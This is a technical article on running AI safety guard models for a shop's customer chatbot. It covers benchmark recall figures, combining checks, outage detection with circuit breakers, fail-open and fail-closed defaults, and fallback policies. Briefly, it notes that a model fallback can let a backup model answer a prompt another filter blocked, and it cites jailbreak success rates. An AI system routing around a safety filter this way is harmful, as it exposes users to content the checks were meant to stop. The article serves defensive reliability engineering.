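*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) argues that recall should come first because missing a harmful text is riskier than flagging a harmless one. It tested 14 open guards on 79,331 English texts. Qwen3Guard, with 4 billion parameters, had the highest recall, catching 83.97% of harmful texts. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion, missed 67%, and gpt-oss-safeguard, with 20 billion, missed 75%.

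Those misses depend on what the benchmark counts as harmful. About 73% of its harmful texts and all of its harmless ones come from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. Harsh and colleagues labelled these texts harmful if Perspective API had scored them above 0.5 on any of seven measures of toxicity, so the benchmark mostly measures how closely a guard's verdicts match Perspective's. Llama Guard 4 has no category for swearing and caught only 12% of the profanity, but it caught 92% of HarmBench's requests for harmful help. The HarmBench figure is more useful to a shop that doesn't mind swearing.

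gpt-oss-safeguard caught only 36% of the harmful texts labelled by human annotators. A mismatch between policy and labels is a weaker explanation here, because Harsh and colleagues gave the model policies based on their own categories. The cause may be a weakness in the model or in the policies they wrote.

The labels also depend heavily on the cutoff. If Harsh and colleagues had required a Perspective score above 0.6, 57% of the harmful texts from RealToxicityPrompts would have counted as harmless. Each score also averages the opening of a text and its continuation, but they say they tested the guards only on prompts. If so, some guards may have been marked down because of continuations they weren't given.

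Recall also doesn't measure false alarms. The published recall and precision imply that Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged about 46% of harmless texts and gpt-oss-safeguard about 7%. A shop would probably see much lower rates, because about four in five of the harmless texts had Perspective scores between 0.3 and 0.5, and few questions about parcels are that close to being toxic.

As in RabakBench, Qwen3Guard benefits from having its "controversial" verdict counted as a flag. When Harsh and colleagues counted it as safe, Qwen3Guard's recall fell to 46.75%, which would have ranked tenth, and its implied false-positive rate fell to about 7%. At roughly the same false-positive rate, gpt-oss-safeguard had a recall of 25%. Qwen3Guard is still clearly ahead on this benchmark, but by much less than the original ranking suggests.

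Artificial Analysis argues more convincingly that the right balance between recall and false alarms depends on the product. It tested guards on 7,232 prompts from three datasets and reports recall separately from the share of harmless prompts that each guard allows. One dataset includes 250 harmless prompts with words that often appear in harmful ones, which exposes guards that react to vocabulary alone. Artificial Analysis recommends prioritising fewer false alarms for consumer chat and creative tools, and recall for clinical tools and child safety. It made the benchmark with NVIDIA, whose guards are among those tested, which is a reason for caution about the ranking, but the advice to weigh both errors doesn't favour any supplier.

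The disagreement is really about costs. If p is the probability that a text is harmful, flagging it is worthwhile when

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

In the opening example, the guard with the worse rates flags 31 harmless requests for every harmful one it catches. Running it makes sense only if missing a harmful request is worse than flagging 31 harmless ones. With the better rates, that number is 1.7.

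The shop might well accept 31 false alarms to catch one message about suicide, especially if a flag triggers an offer of help instead of a refusal, but it would be unlikely to accept that many to catch one swear word. Human review doesn't remove the problem, because at 30 seconds per flag, it would take 228 hours of work a day with the worse rates and 21 with the better ones.

### Combining two checks

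A second check can raise recall or reduce false alarms, depending on how the shop combines the verdicts. If two checks have recalls r₁ and r₂ and false-positive rates f₁ and f₂, and their errors are independent, the results are:

| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Either check can block | 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) | 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) |
| Both checks must agree | r₁ × r₂ | f₁ × f₂ |

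If two independent checks each have 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, blocking text when either one flags it gives 96% recall but nearly doubles the false alarms. Blocking only when both flag it nearly eliminates false alarms but cuts recall to 64%.

These formulas are too optimistic when the checks share training data. Suppose that one harmful request in ten uses slang that appears in neither guard's training examples, so both guards miss it. Each guard also misses 11.1% of the other harmful requests, independently, which brings its total misses to 20%. Together they miss

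0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111² = 11.1%

instead of the 4% that the independence formula predicts. False alarms can overlap in the same way. If both guards learned to flag the same harmless phrase, and it appears in 1% of harmless requests, the shop's day would look like this:

| Rule | Independent errors: caught | Independent errors: wrongly flagged | Shared errors: caught | Shared errors: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
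| One check alone | 800 | 1,980 | 800 | 1,980 |
| Either can block | 960 | 3,920 | 889 | 2,960 |
| Both must agree | 640 | 40 | 711 | 1,000 |

The independence formula overstates the gain in recall when either check can block, and it greatly understates the false alarms when both must agree. In this example, the formula gives 40 false alarms in the second case, but the actual number is 1,000.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) notes that language models trained on similar data or with similar designs tend to make the same mistakes. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the effect on 560 harmful actions proposed for AI agents. A set of pattern rules missed 13.4% of them, and a language model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. Used together, they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Two language models that each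 missed 10.5% missed 5.2% together, nearly five times the expected 1.1%.

Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang could not determine how much of the overlap in their errors came from similar models and how much from actions that are hard for any judge. Pairing rules with a model is still likely to work better, if the rules cover the subject. The rules missed 53% of harmful actions in a set about cloud systems and other areas they weren't written for.

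Adding a second check can also appear to help only because the two checks together flag more texts. Karne tested pairs of guards and probes on 344 harmful requests that a language model answers in some wordings and refuses in others. The best single guard missed 153 of them at a 1% false-positive rate. Adding a second guard reduced the misses to 108, but the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. When the first guard's threshold was loosened until it also flagged 1.8%, it missed 116 on its own. When Karne limited each pair to a combined false-positive rate of 1%, no pair in which either member could block a request beat the best single guard.

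Before paying for a second check, the shop should run both checks on the same labelled messages and count how many harmful ones they both miss. It should then compare the pair with the better single check at the same false-positive rate.

### A separate threshold for the fallback guard

The local fallback needs its own threshold because scores from different models aren't directly comparable. OpenAI says it calibrates its moderation scores to reflect how likely a text is to match a category. A small generative guard also gives scores between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of harm.

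The chance of harm at a given score depends on how common harmful texts are in the traffic, even if the score is well calibrated. Suppose half the calibration texts were harmful, and 80% of the texts scoring 0.8 were harmful, which is odds of 4 to 1. In the shop, harmless requests outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1, so the odds of harm at the same score fall to 4 to 99, or about a 4% chance.

*When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) shows how much thresholds can differ between models. It compares six small models that decide when an assistant should offer a hint, which isn't a safety task but raises the same problem. The threshold that kept false alarms at 2% varied more than threefold. In the worst case, using another model's threshold lowered F1 by 28 points.

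The shop should therefore score its stored sample with both the hosted check and the local guard, and choose a threshold for each that gives the same false-positive rate. If the software reports only "safe" or "unsafe", the developer may still be able to get a score from the model itself, as Karne did with the probability of the "unsafe" token. A local guard that returns only one overall score can't reproduce the hosted check's category thresholds, so it needs a single threshold that works for all categories.

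Two guards with the same false-positive rate can still differ in recall, so the shop needs to know the recall of each before it decides whether to use stricter settings during an outage. It should store each threshold with the name and version of its model, so that switching to the local guard also switches the threshold.

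## Detecting an outage and switching to the local guard

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI reported elevated errors in 14 parts of its API, including Chat Completions (one of the main interfaces to its models), Moderations and Login (*Elevated Errors On API*, 2026). Ten days later, it reported errors only in Chat Completions and Responses, and only for one model (*Elevated error rates for gpt-6 Luna API requests*, 2026). A guard that treats every OpenAI outage as a complete one would have stopped using a working moderation endpoint on 19 November. The shop's code therefore has to track the status of each model and endpoint separately.

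### Why separate endpoints fail together

The moderation endpoint and the chat models run different software but share underlying systems. OpenAI's *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT* describes an outage of more than three and a half hours on 21 November 2023, which Android Authority's *ChatGPT back up after hours long outage* (2023) reported the same day. Maintenance on one database took down both of its read replicas, which are copies that answer queries. The service that relied on them checks credentials across the company, both for users and for internal services that call each other. Requests for moderation scores and chat replies can both fail at that step, before any model processes the text.

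Endpoints that share a database can still fail to different degrees. During the outage, OpenAI reported that chat completions were barely affected but that endpoints that don't generate completions were partly affected. Moderation is one of those endpoints, so a chatbot could have kept answering while some of its hosted checks failed. Recovery from a database failure in February 2023 was also uneven. According to OpenAI's *Outage on all models* (2023), completions came back at about 2 a.m., but some other services had problems until 1:30 p.m.

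Other shared systems have failed too. On 8 November 2023, OpenAI's request-routing servers ran out of memory, causing significant failures on every model and endpoint. A year later, a change to global infrastructure settings caused timeouts. OpenAI's *Elevated Error Rate for ChatGPT and API* (2024) lists two chat models and an embedding model among the worst affected, so a local classifier that depends on hosted embeddings could have failed along with the chatbot. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language model services.

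### How much downtime a hosted check adds

AWS's *Availability* distinguishes hard dependencies, whose failure stops the application, from soft ones, whose failure the application can compensate for. If a guard fails closed and has no fallback, the hosted check is a hard dependency. For independent failures, the availabilities multiply:

availability of the chatbot = availability of the model × availability of the check

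If the language model API and the hosted guard are each up 99.9% of the time, a chatbot that needs both is up about 99.8% of the time. Over a 30-day month (43,200 minutes), needing both doubles the downtime from about 43 minutes to 86. Failing open, which means letting messages through when the guard is down, keeps the downtime at about 43 minutes but leaves the chatbot running without the hosted guard's verdicts for about another 43.

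| How the two services fail | What the application does | Minutes without answers | Minutes of unchecked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | Fails closed | 86 | 0 |
| Independently | Fails open | 43 | 43 |
| Always together | Either | 43 | 0 |
| Always together | Switches to another company's model and fails open | 0 | 43 |

When the two services always fail together, the check adds no downtime unless the shop switches to a backup model, as in the last row (which assumes that the backup stays up). The incidents at OpenAI suggest that failures of the two services are partly correlated.

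A local fallback turns the hosted check into a soft dependency. If the two guards fail independently, the chance that both are down is the product of their failure rates. If the local guard is also up 99.9% of the time, both are down for 0.0001% of the month, or about 2.6 seconds. That figure is far too optimistic to rely on. If a forgotten bug stops the local guard from taking over in one out of ten outages, the shop has about four unchecked minutes a month, nearly a hundred times as long.

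The shop also needs to measure availability itself instead of assuming 99.9%. OpenAI averages the availability figures on its status page over all customers, models and types of error, so the availability one customer gets from one endpoint can be quite different. If the shop logs once a minute whether each service answered, it can see how often both fail at the same time.

### From a timeout to the local guard

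The switch has four parts: a timeout, a limit on retries, a circuit breaker, and a way back to the hosted check.

**The timeout.** By default, OpenAI's Python library waits ten minutes for an answer and retries twice if the call times out, so a moderation call that hangs could hold up a customer's message for half an hour. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends first choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms, meaning healthy calls that time out. If 0.1% is acceptable, the timeout should be the time within which 99.9% of normal calls finish, plus an allowance for network delay when the call crosses the internet. Suppose this comes to one second for the shop. With one input check and three output checks per request, the shop makes 400,000 checks a day, so about 400 healthy calls a day will time out, which the local guard can easily handle.

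The developer should also find out what the timer covers. An Amazon service with a 20-millisecond timeout failed briefly after each new release because the timer included setting up a secure connection. Amazon fixed this by opening the connections before sending customer requests to the new servers.

**Retries.** A retry helps when a single call fails by chance, but it adds load when the service is overloaded. AWS advises waiting longer after each failure, adding a random delay so that clients don't all retry together, and retrying in only one layer of the software. If the library makes three attempts and the gateway around it also makes three, one check can turn into nine calls. When a customer is waiting for a check, one retry is enough. The shop can set the library's `max_retries` to 0 and put that retry in the guard's code, where the circuit breaker can count each failed attempt.

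The fallback also needs protection from excessive retries. *ContinuityBench* (2026), a study of switching between model providers, warns that retries suited to a large main provider can overwhelm a backup with a strict rate limit. A local guard on one GPU has a similar limit, even if it is undocumented.

**The circuit breaker.** This is code that stops calling a failing service for a while. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* gives it three states, named after an electrical circuit, so "closed" means that calls are flowing normally:

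1. Closed: the guard calls the hosted endpoint and counts recent failures. If there are too many within a set time, the breaker opens.
2. Open: the guard stops calling the endpoint and sends every text to the local guard at once. A timer starts.
3. Half-open: when the timer runs out, the guard lets a few calls through to the endpoint. If enough of them succeed, the breaker closes. If any fails, it opens again and the timer restarts.

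Default settings may not suit a small application. In Microsoft's library for .NET, the breaker opens when 10% of calls fail, but only if there are at least 100 calls in 30 seconds. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Policy Fine-tuning Best Practice* (2025) recommends starting at 50% instead, and notes that each machine counts its own calls. The shop averages 139 checks in 30 seconds. If it splits them between two machines, each handles about 70, so at average traffic neither breaker would open even if every call failed.

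AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* gives example settings that work better here. The breaker opens when the error rate reaches 50% over a minute or after five timeouts in a row, and it tests the service again after 30 seconds. Five timeouts in a row accumulate quickly even with light traffic.

**Returning to the hosted endpoint.** The breaker should restore traffic gradually, rather than all at once after one successful call. After the November 2023 routing failure, OpenAI limited incoming traffic and then increased it slowly. OpenAI's *Error codes* also describes a "Slow Down" error for customers whose traffic jumps suddenly, and tells them to hold their old rate for at least 15 minutes before increasing it again. The shop could send a tenth of its checks to the hosted endpoint first, then half, then all.

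Brooker (2019), an engineer at AWS, points out that a partial failure makes it hard to tell which side is healthy, and that a system can fail over to the broken one. A test call should therefore use a message whose correct verdict the shop already knows. If a plainly threatening message scores near zero, the endpoint is still faulty even though it is responding.

### The same outage with and without a breaker

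A larger application might receive 50 requests a second and run one input check on each. The hosted endpoint normally answers in 200 milliseconds, but then it hangs for ten minutes. The guard uses a one-second timeout, waits 0.2 seconds, retries once, and then switches to a local guard that takes 15 milliseconds.

Without a breaker, every customer waits for both attempts to fail:

1 + 0.2 + 1 + 0.015 = 2.2 seconds

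A breaker set to open after five timeouts in a row opens about 1.1 seconds into the outage. The 55 requests waiting at that point each stop when their first attempt times out, because the open breaker blocks retries. Later requests get a local verdict in 15 milliseconds, except for one every 30 seconds that tests the endpoint.

| During the ten minutes | No breaker | Breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Usual wait for the input check | 2.2 seconds | 15 milliseconds |
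| Requests delayed by a second or more | 30,000 | about 75 |
| Calls to the failed endpoint | 60,000 | about 75 |
| Requests waiting at any moment | 110 | usually 1 or 2 |

In normal operation, about ten requests are waiting at any moment. Each waiting request holds memory and a connection, so an increase from 10 to 110 can break parts of the application unrelated to moderation. With the library's default timeout of ten minutes, all 30,000 requests would still be waiting when the outage ended.

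If the breaker opened only after half the calls in a 30-second window had failed, it would take more than ten seconds to open, because the window would still contain successful calls from before the outage.

Amazon's engineers argue that a circuit breaker adds a second mode of operation that is hard to test and can lengthen recovery. They prefer to limit retries with a token bucket. Each retry uses a token, tokens return at a fixed rate, and when they run out the client can retry only at that rate. This protects the failing service well but doesn't limit first attempts, so each customer in the example would still wait a full second before the local guard took over. For a check that must finish before a customer gets a reply, a breaker is worth the extra mode of operation if the shop tests that mode.

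The shop needs one breaker for the moderation endpoint and another for the model. Both might have opened on 9 November, but only the model's on 19 November. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* adds that when many calls run at once, the first failure should set the time of the next test, and later failures shouldn't postpone it.

### Five kinds of failure

A failed check can mean several things, and some of them won't improve with waiting. UC San Diego, in the guide to its own model API, tells developers to identify errors by their status code and structured fields, never by the wording of the message. For OpenAI's API, the cases look like this:

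| Failure | How it appears | What the guard should do |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Connection error, or status 500 or 503 | Retry once, use the local guard, count it towards opening the breaker |
| Rate limit | Status 429, often with a `Retry-After` time | Use the local guard until that time has passed |
| Expired or revoked key | Status 401 | Open the breaker at once, don't retry, alert a person |
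| Slow answer | Timeout | Use the local guard and count it |
| Unusable answer | Success code, but the scores are missing or don't fit the record | Treat it as no verdict, use the local guard, count it and log it separately |

OpenAI uses status 429 for rate limits, but also when a customer has run out of credit or reached a spending limit, which retrying can't fix. In those cases, the field `error.code` contains a value such as `credit_balance_exhausted`, and the guard should react as it would to an expired key. OpenAI applies rate limits to the whole organisation, so the shop's nightly job for drafting review replies could use up the allowance that the chatbot needs.

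A connection error may come from a problem on the shop's side. OpenAI lists the customer's network, proxy settings, security certificates and firewall among the causes. If the model and the endpoint become unreachable in the same second while other customers report no trouble, those are the first things to check.

Errors caused by a single text shouldn't count towards tripping the breaker. If the endpoint rejects a message because it is too long or badly encoded, the local guard can check just that message. If these errors did count, a customer who keeps pasting in huge documents could switch everybody else to the fallback.

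The hardest failure to detect is an answer in the right format with the wrong content. *Governed MCP* (2026), which puts a safety check in front of an AI agent's tools, blocks a call when the model behind the check is unavailable. That rule can't catch a model that returns a well-formed but wrong probability, so the system also runs a calibration check on startup. The shop can run a similar check by sending both guards a few messages with known verdicts every few minutes.

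The log should record which failure triggered each switch. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Airbnb's support assistant logs infrastructure failures, such as timeouts, separately from policy failures, such as having no permitted action, because different teams have to fix them. At the shop, staff have to wait for an outage to end, but an engineer has to deal with an expired key, and someone in accounts probably has to deal with a spending limit.

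### Reusing old verdicts

A guard that stores its verdicts can reuse them for texts it has already checked, even when the endpoint is down. tianpan.co's *Build vs Buy for Guardrails* recommends storing each verdict under a key that combines a hash of the text, the policy version, and the version of the hosted service. If any of these changes, the old verdict no longer applies.

The shop needs two more parts, which are whether the text is a message or a reply and any context the check used. The first matters because the guard can have a different threshold for messages and replies. As for context, if the output check reads the customer's message along with the reply, the hash has to cover both, because "Yes, that's safe" can be harmless as an answer about a dishwasher but dangerous as an answer about mixing medicines.

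The blog post suggests a short lifetime for stored verdicts but doesn't give a number. A day is a reasonable starting point. An expiry time mainly protects against changes that the key doesn't capture, such as a provider replacing the model behind an endpoint without changing its name. An hour would protect better against such changes, but most of the store would expire before the end of an outage like the one in November 2023. The guard should never store a failed check, and it should keep local verdicts under their own keys so that they aren't mistaken for hosted ones after the outage.

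tianpan.co also claims that stored verdicts can serve a substantial fraction of traffic during an outage, but gives no data, and for a chatbot this seems unlikely. A hash matches only identical text, so one different order number means a new check. Suppose that 10% of the shop's incoming messages are exact repeats, such as "hello" or the text of a button. The model words almost every reply afresh, so the three output checks per request find nothing in the store, and stored verdicts cover only 2.5% of all checks. The repeats are also mostly harmless. A new threat still needs a guard that can read it.

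### Running the local guard all the time

Amazon almost never uses fallbacks, and AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* explains why with an outage from around 2001. Amazon's website had started showing shipping speeds, which each web server read from a local cache. If the cache failed, the server queried the main database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time and every server queried the database, which locked up. That took down the whole website and Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have missed the shipping speeds.

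The article generally advises making the main system more reliable or letting the caller handle the error. Neither helps the shop much, because it can't improve OpenAI's endpoint and its caller is a customer waiting for an answer. The article also advises running a fallback continuously alongside the main path if the fallback is essential, which suits the shop well because bugs in the fallback then show up during normal operation.

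The shop has three options:

- Start the local guard when the hosted check fails. This uses no computing power until then, but loading several gigabytes of weights takes time, during which there is no verdict. A missing file or an expired certificate will also come to light at the worst moment.
- Keep it loaded but idle. It can then answer at once, but nobody knows whether it can handle full traffic.
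- Send it every text, alongside the hosted check. The local verdict is then already waiting when a hosted call times out, and the shop learns every day whether the guard can keep up.

The third option takes little compute on a GPU. At 15 milliseconds per check, the shop's average of 4.6 checks a second keeps the GPU busy about 7% of the time. A slower guard on a CPU may fall behind on a busy evening, and it is better to find that out while the hosted check is still working. If the CPU can't keep up, the shop can send it a sample of the traffic, but a 10% sample would confirm only that the guard works, not that it can handle the full load.

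AWS goes further and suggests choosing at random between the two answers, so that both paths count equally. For a guard, this would let the weaker local check decide half the cases, so it is better to log the local verdict and act on it only when the hosted verdict is missing. The code that acts on the local verdict then rarely runs, which brings back some of the original problem. The remedy is to cause a few outages on purpose.

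### Rehearsing an outage

Sasidharan and colleagues' gateway team at PayPal asked what would happen to a request if each component failed, and recorded the answers in a table. The shop can make a similar table and turn it into a test plan.

| What to cut | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The moderation endpoint | Its breaker opens, the chatbot keeps answering, and the local guard checks every text |
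| The model | The hosted check keeps working, and customers see a short apology or get replies from a backup model |
| Both | Both breakers open, and the local guard checks any replies from a backup model |
| The moderation endpoint and the local guard | The shop's written rule for texts without a verdict takes effect |

Microsoft and AWS both recommend letting an administrator force a breaker open by hand. Doing so is the quickest way to test the local guard, but it skips detection. To test detection too, the shop should set its firewall to silently drop traffic to the endpoint, so that calls hang and time out. Rejecting the traffic would produce instant errors, which are much easier to handle. To test the other failures, a small stand-in server can return a 401, a 429 with a waiting time, and a success code with an empty result.

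The cut should apply to every machine at once, at close to peak load. In Amazon's 2001 outage, the database locked up only when all the servers queried it at the same time, so its engineers concluded that simulating one failed cache would not have revealed the problem. The shop can start with a copy of the system and recorded traffic, then move to the live chatbot once that goes well.

During the rehearsal, someone should watch how long checks take, how many texts are waiting for the local guard, how many calls still reach the endpoint, and which source the log gives for each verdict. For the shop, a pass could mean all of the following:

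- The breaker opens within ten seconds of the cut.
- After that, 99% of checks finish within 100 milliseconds.
- Every text has a verdict in the log, with the local guard as its source and the local guard's own threshold.
- A set of harmful and harmless test messages gets the expected verdicts.
- An alert reaches a person within five minutes and names the right fault.
- When the connection returns, the hosted check takes over again within five minutes, in stages and without anyone's help.

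When the rehearsal also cuts the local guard, the third condition changes, and the log must contain an empty decision and the rule that the application followed. A chatbot can stay up throughout and still fail the rehearsal. If the log contains ten minutes of replies with no decision and no rule, the shop has been failing open without choosing to.

The shop should repeat the exercise after every change to the guard, the gateway or the network, and every few months even if nothing has changed, because keys and certificates expire.

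## Deciding what to allow while only the local guard is running

Suppose the hosted moderation endpoint is down for an average hour, in which about 4,200 requests arrive, 42 of them harmful. If the local guard has a recall of 60% (an assumed figure) and the same 2% false-positive rate as the hosted check, the simplest policies compare like this:

| Policy | Harmful requests that reach the model | Harmless requests refused |
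|---|---|---|
| Normal service, for comparison | 8 | 83 |
| Fail open | 42 | 0 |
| Fail closed | 0 | 4,125 |
| Rely on the local guard | 17 | 83 |

These counts give the same weight to a swear word and a request for dangerous instructions, so the shop will do better if it chooses separately for each kind of content and action instead of using the local guard as a compromise for all of them. During the outage, it can also offer fewer functions or hold some messages until the hosted check is back.

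### Five ways to act without a hosted verdict

Failing open makes sense when a miss does little harm, because 99 in 100 requests are harmless and the model's refusal training still stops some of the rest. LangWatch, whose gateway blocks unchecked replies by default, suggests failing open for low-stakes traffic. Failing open works badly when the guard was the only protection on a subject. For example, nothing would enforce the shop's rule against medical advice.

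Penserai argues that its own guard should fail closed, blocking an action if the check did not run, because an operator who turns on a safety check has asked for that check to run. This is convincing for a refund but less so for a chat. Without a local guard, failing closed would also turn away up to 400 of the shop's customers on a normal day, because some checks time out even when the external guard is working.

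A local guard gives a verdict on every text it can read, though with lower recall than the hosted check. It is weakest on content outside its categories. A guard that was not trained to recognise self-harm returns "allow" for a suicidal message, and the log looks normal. The developer should list in advance which of the hosted check's categories, languages and file types the local guard does not cover, and treat that content as having no verdict.

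Offering fewer functions limits the damage when the local guard misses something harmful, without requiring a better guard. The chatbot could still look up parcels but not issue refunds. But some customers urgently need the missing function, such as someone trying to cancel an order before it ships. The shop also has to remove the refund tool from the model's tool list and mention the change in the system prompt, or the chatbot may offer refunds that the code will block.

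A held message still gets the full hosted check, but later. That suits the nightly job that drafts replies to reviews, because nobody is waiting. In a live chat, a customer won't wait through an outage like the one in November 2023, which lasted more than three hours, and "cancel my order" may be out of date by the time the hosted check is available again. The shop should ask the customer to confirm a held request before acting on it.

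### What products do by default

Many teams never decide what to allow while only the local guard is running. tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026) describes this as a decision someone made by accident, often a library author.

By default, the library in DataRobot's *Moderations guardrails* waits ten seconds for a guard to respond and then allows the text unchecked. LiteLLM's integration for XecGuard, a hosted service, blocks the request if it can't reach the service. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for the WildGuard model also blocks if the model answers but the wrapper can't find a verdict in the answer, according to its documentation page, *WildGuard*.

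The same service can fail open (let text through) or fail closed (block it), depending on the wrapper. Google's Model Armor, for example, screens prompts and replies. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* says that Google's own integration skips screening and continues if Model Armor is unreachable, and warns that this can expose unscreened text. LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor* describes a wrapper that blocks the request in that case, and TrueFoundry's *Google Model Armor Guardrail Integration* describes one that ignores errors. With Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's built-in filter fails open, while MuleSoft's gateway policy waits up to five seconds and then rejects the request.

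The names of the settings can mislead too. In OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its guardrail library, "Fail-Safe Mode" means the request continues when a check fails to run, while "Fail-Secure" mode raises an error. In AgentSea's *lib/agent_sea/guardrail/llm_guard.ex*, a guard gets its verdict from a language model, and a comment uses "fail safe" to mean allowing a text when that verdict is ambiguous. Setting `fail_open` to false doesn't block such texts, because it covers only errors from the provider.

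Some products need more than one setting for handling failures. Fiddler's *LiteLLM Guardrails* describes two with opposite defaults. If LiteLLM can't reach Fiddler's service, it blocks the request. If a detector inside the service times out, Fiddler allows the request and returns a success code, so LiteLLM can't detect the failure. Fiddler keeps this default for backward compatibility and recommends changing it where security matters. Cisco's *Fail modes* mainly explains three settings in one product that all use the words "fail open" and "fail closed".

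| Product and failure | Default | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| DataRobot, timeout | Allow | `timeout_action` |
| LiteLLM with XecGuard, unreachable | Block | `block_on_error` |
| LiteLLM with Model Armor, error | Block | `fail_on_error` |
| TrueFoundry with Model Armor, error | Allow | Enforcing Strategy |
| MuleSoft with Azure, error or timeout | Block | Fail Open |
| OpenAI's guardrail library, check fails to run | Allow | `raise_guardrail_errors` |
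| AgentSea, provider error | Allow | `fail_open` |
| Fiddler, service unreachable | Block | `unreachable_fallback` |
| Fiddler, detector failure | Allow | `failure_mode` |

Defaults can change between releases, so the surest test is to disconnect the guard on a test machine, send a message and see whether it reaches the model. The developer should then repeat the test with a stand-in guard that answers with nonsense.

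### A decision table for the shop

| Content or action | Harm of a miss | Harm of a wrong block | Can the shop undo the error? | In fallback mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | A rude reply, perhaps a screenshot of it | A customer has to rephrase a question | Mostly, with an apology | Allow it in messages; check replies against a word list |
| Personal data | A card number reaches the provider, or one customer sees another's address | A parcel number disappears from a message | A leak, no; a masked number, yes | Mask it with the local rule |
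| Self-harm | Someone in danger gets no help | Someone in distress feels turned away | Perhaps not, in either case | Show a stored help message and keep the chat open |
| Dangerous instructions | Someone gets instructions that work | A customer can't find out how to use a drain cleaner | A miss, no; a wrong block, yes, through staff | Block, even if the verdict is "unsure" |
| Refund | Money goes to the wrong person | A customer waits a few hours for money | A wrong payment, sometimes; a delay, yes | Pay small refunds that pass the shop's own rules; hold the rest for staff |

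The last two rows are stricter than in normal service because the shop can correct a wrong block later but often can't undo the effects of a harmful request that the guard misses. Suppose a lower threshold would raise the local guard's recall from 60% to 75% and its false-positive rate from 2% to 5%. In an hour, the guard would catch about six more harmful requests and refuse about 124 more harmless ones, or about 20 for each extra catch. That could be acceptable for dangerous instructions, but not for profanity.

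The handling of personal data changes least, because the rule for card numbers already runs locally. Tool calls need more care than messages, since a tool that receives a masked email address would try to send mail to it. Fiddler therefore always blocks a tool call with personal data in its arguments rather than masking the data. A shop that emails receipts can't block every call containing an email address, but its code can check that the address belongs to the logged-in customer.

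For refunds, the shop can calculate a limit:

largest refund to pay at once = cost of holding a refund / share of refunds that are wrong

If holding a refund costs $0.50 in staff time, and 1% of the refunds that pass the shop's rules are wrong, the limit is $50. If the share of wrong refunds rises to 5% during an outage, the limit falls to $10. The formula assumes the shop never gets a wrong payment back. The shop also needs a daily limit per customer, because many small refunds can add up to a large one.

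### Self-harm

When a customer's message is flagged for self-harm, the reply should offer help, whichever check raised the flag. A person who has just written that they want to die may take a bare refusal as one more rejection and stop asking for help. Refusing a harmless question is less serious because the customer loses only a minute.

The help message needs no network if the shop stores it with the application. It should include the emergency number and a crisis line for the customer's country, and how to reach staff if any are on duty. It shouldn't mention rules or violations, and the customer should be able to keep writing. Someone with clinical training should review the wording, and the shop has to check regularly that the phone numbers still work.

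This message does little harm when the flag is wrong, so the threshold for showing it can be low. At a false-positive rate of 5%, about 200 customers an hour would see it unnecessarily, but if it appears above the normal answer, they still find out where their parcel is. A flagged reply, however, may contain something dangerous, so the application should withhold it and show only the help message.

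Some local guards return "unsafe" without a category. The application then can't tell a suicidal message from a threat, so every refusal it shows should include the crisis line. A permanent link to help in the chat window is also worth having, because it doesn't depend on any check.

### Switching to another model

If the main model goes down, the safest response is a short apology, because the chatbot then generates nothing that could be harmful. The riskiest is to switch to another model while the hosted check is also down. The switch removes the first provider's refusal training, filters and account monitoring, so the local guard may be the only remaining layer that the shop has tested.

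By default, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, moves a failed request to another host of the same model. The refusal training stays the same, but a filter run by the original host, such as Microsoft's, no longer applies. Switching to a different model is optional because the customer's answer then comes from a different system.

Once a developer turns that option on, any error, including a moderation flag, can trigger a switch to the next model on the list by default, according to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*. That model may then answer a prompt that the previous model's filter blocked. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* treats content-policy refusals separately from other errors, so a developer can set up a backup for outages only.

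Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes almost the reverse. Anthropic's API can retry a request on another Claude model, but only after a safety classifier has declined it, never because of an outage. Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to its capability, so a less capable model may be able to answer safely. In the default mode, Anthropic chooses that model. OpenRouter accepts the same `fallbacks` parameter but also applies it to outages and rate limits. Moving code from one service to the other therefore changes when it falls back, even if the `fallbacks` line stays the same.

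A backup from a large provider may also have fewer filters running than the developer expects. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* says the four adjustable filters on Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, which cover hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content, are off by default. Filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information always run. A developer who switches from Azure to Gemini during an outage would lose Microsoft's default blocking unless they had already set Google's thresholds.

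When the shop runs a model on its own hardware, nobody else is filtering. The UK's AI Security Institute notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model. The shop controls access to its own copy, so it can apply these measures, but it has to supply them all itself.

Open models also differ in how often they refuse. In 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique. US reference models responded to 8%. Here is how many of 100 such requests would get through at the shop, if the guard's misses were independent of the model's:

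| | Hosted check (80% recall) | Local guard (60% recall) | No check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model responds to 8% | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Backup model responds to 94% | 19 | 38 | 94 |

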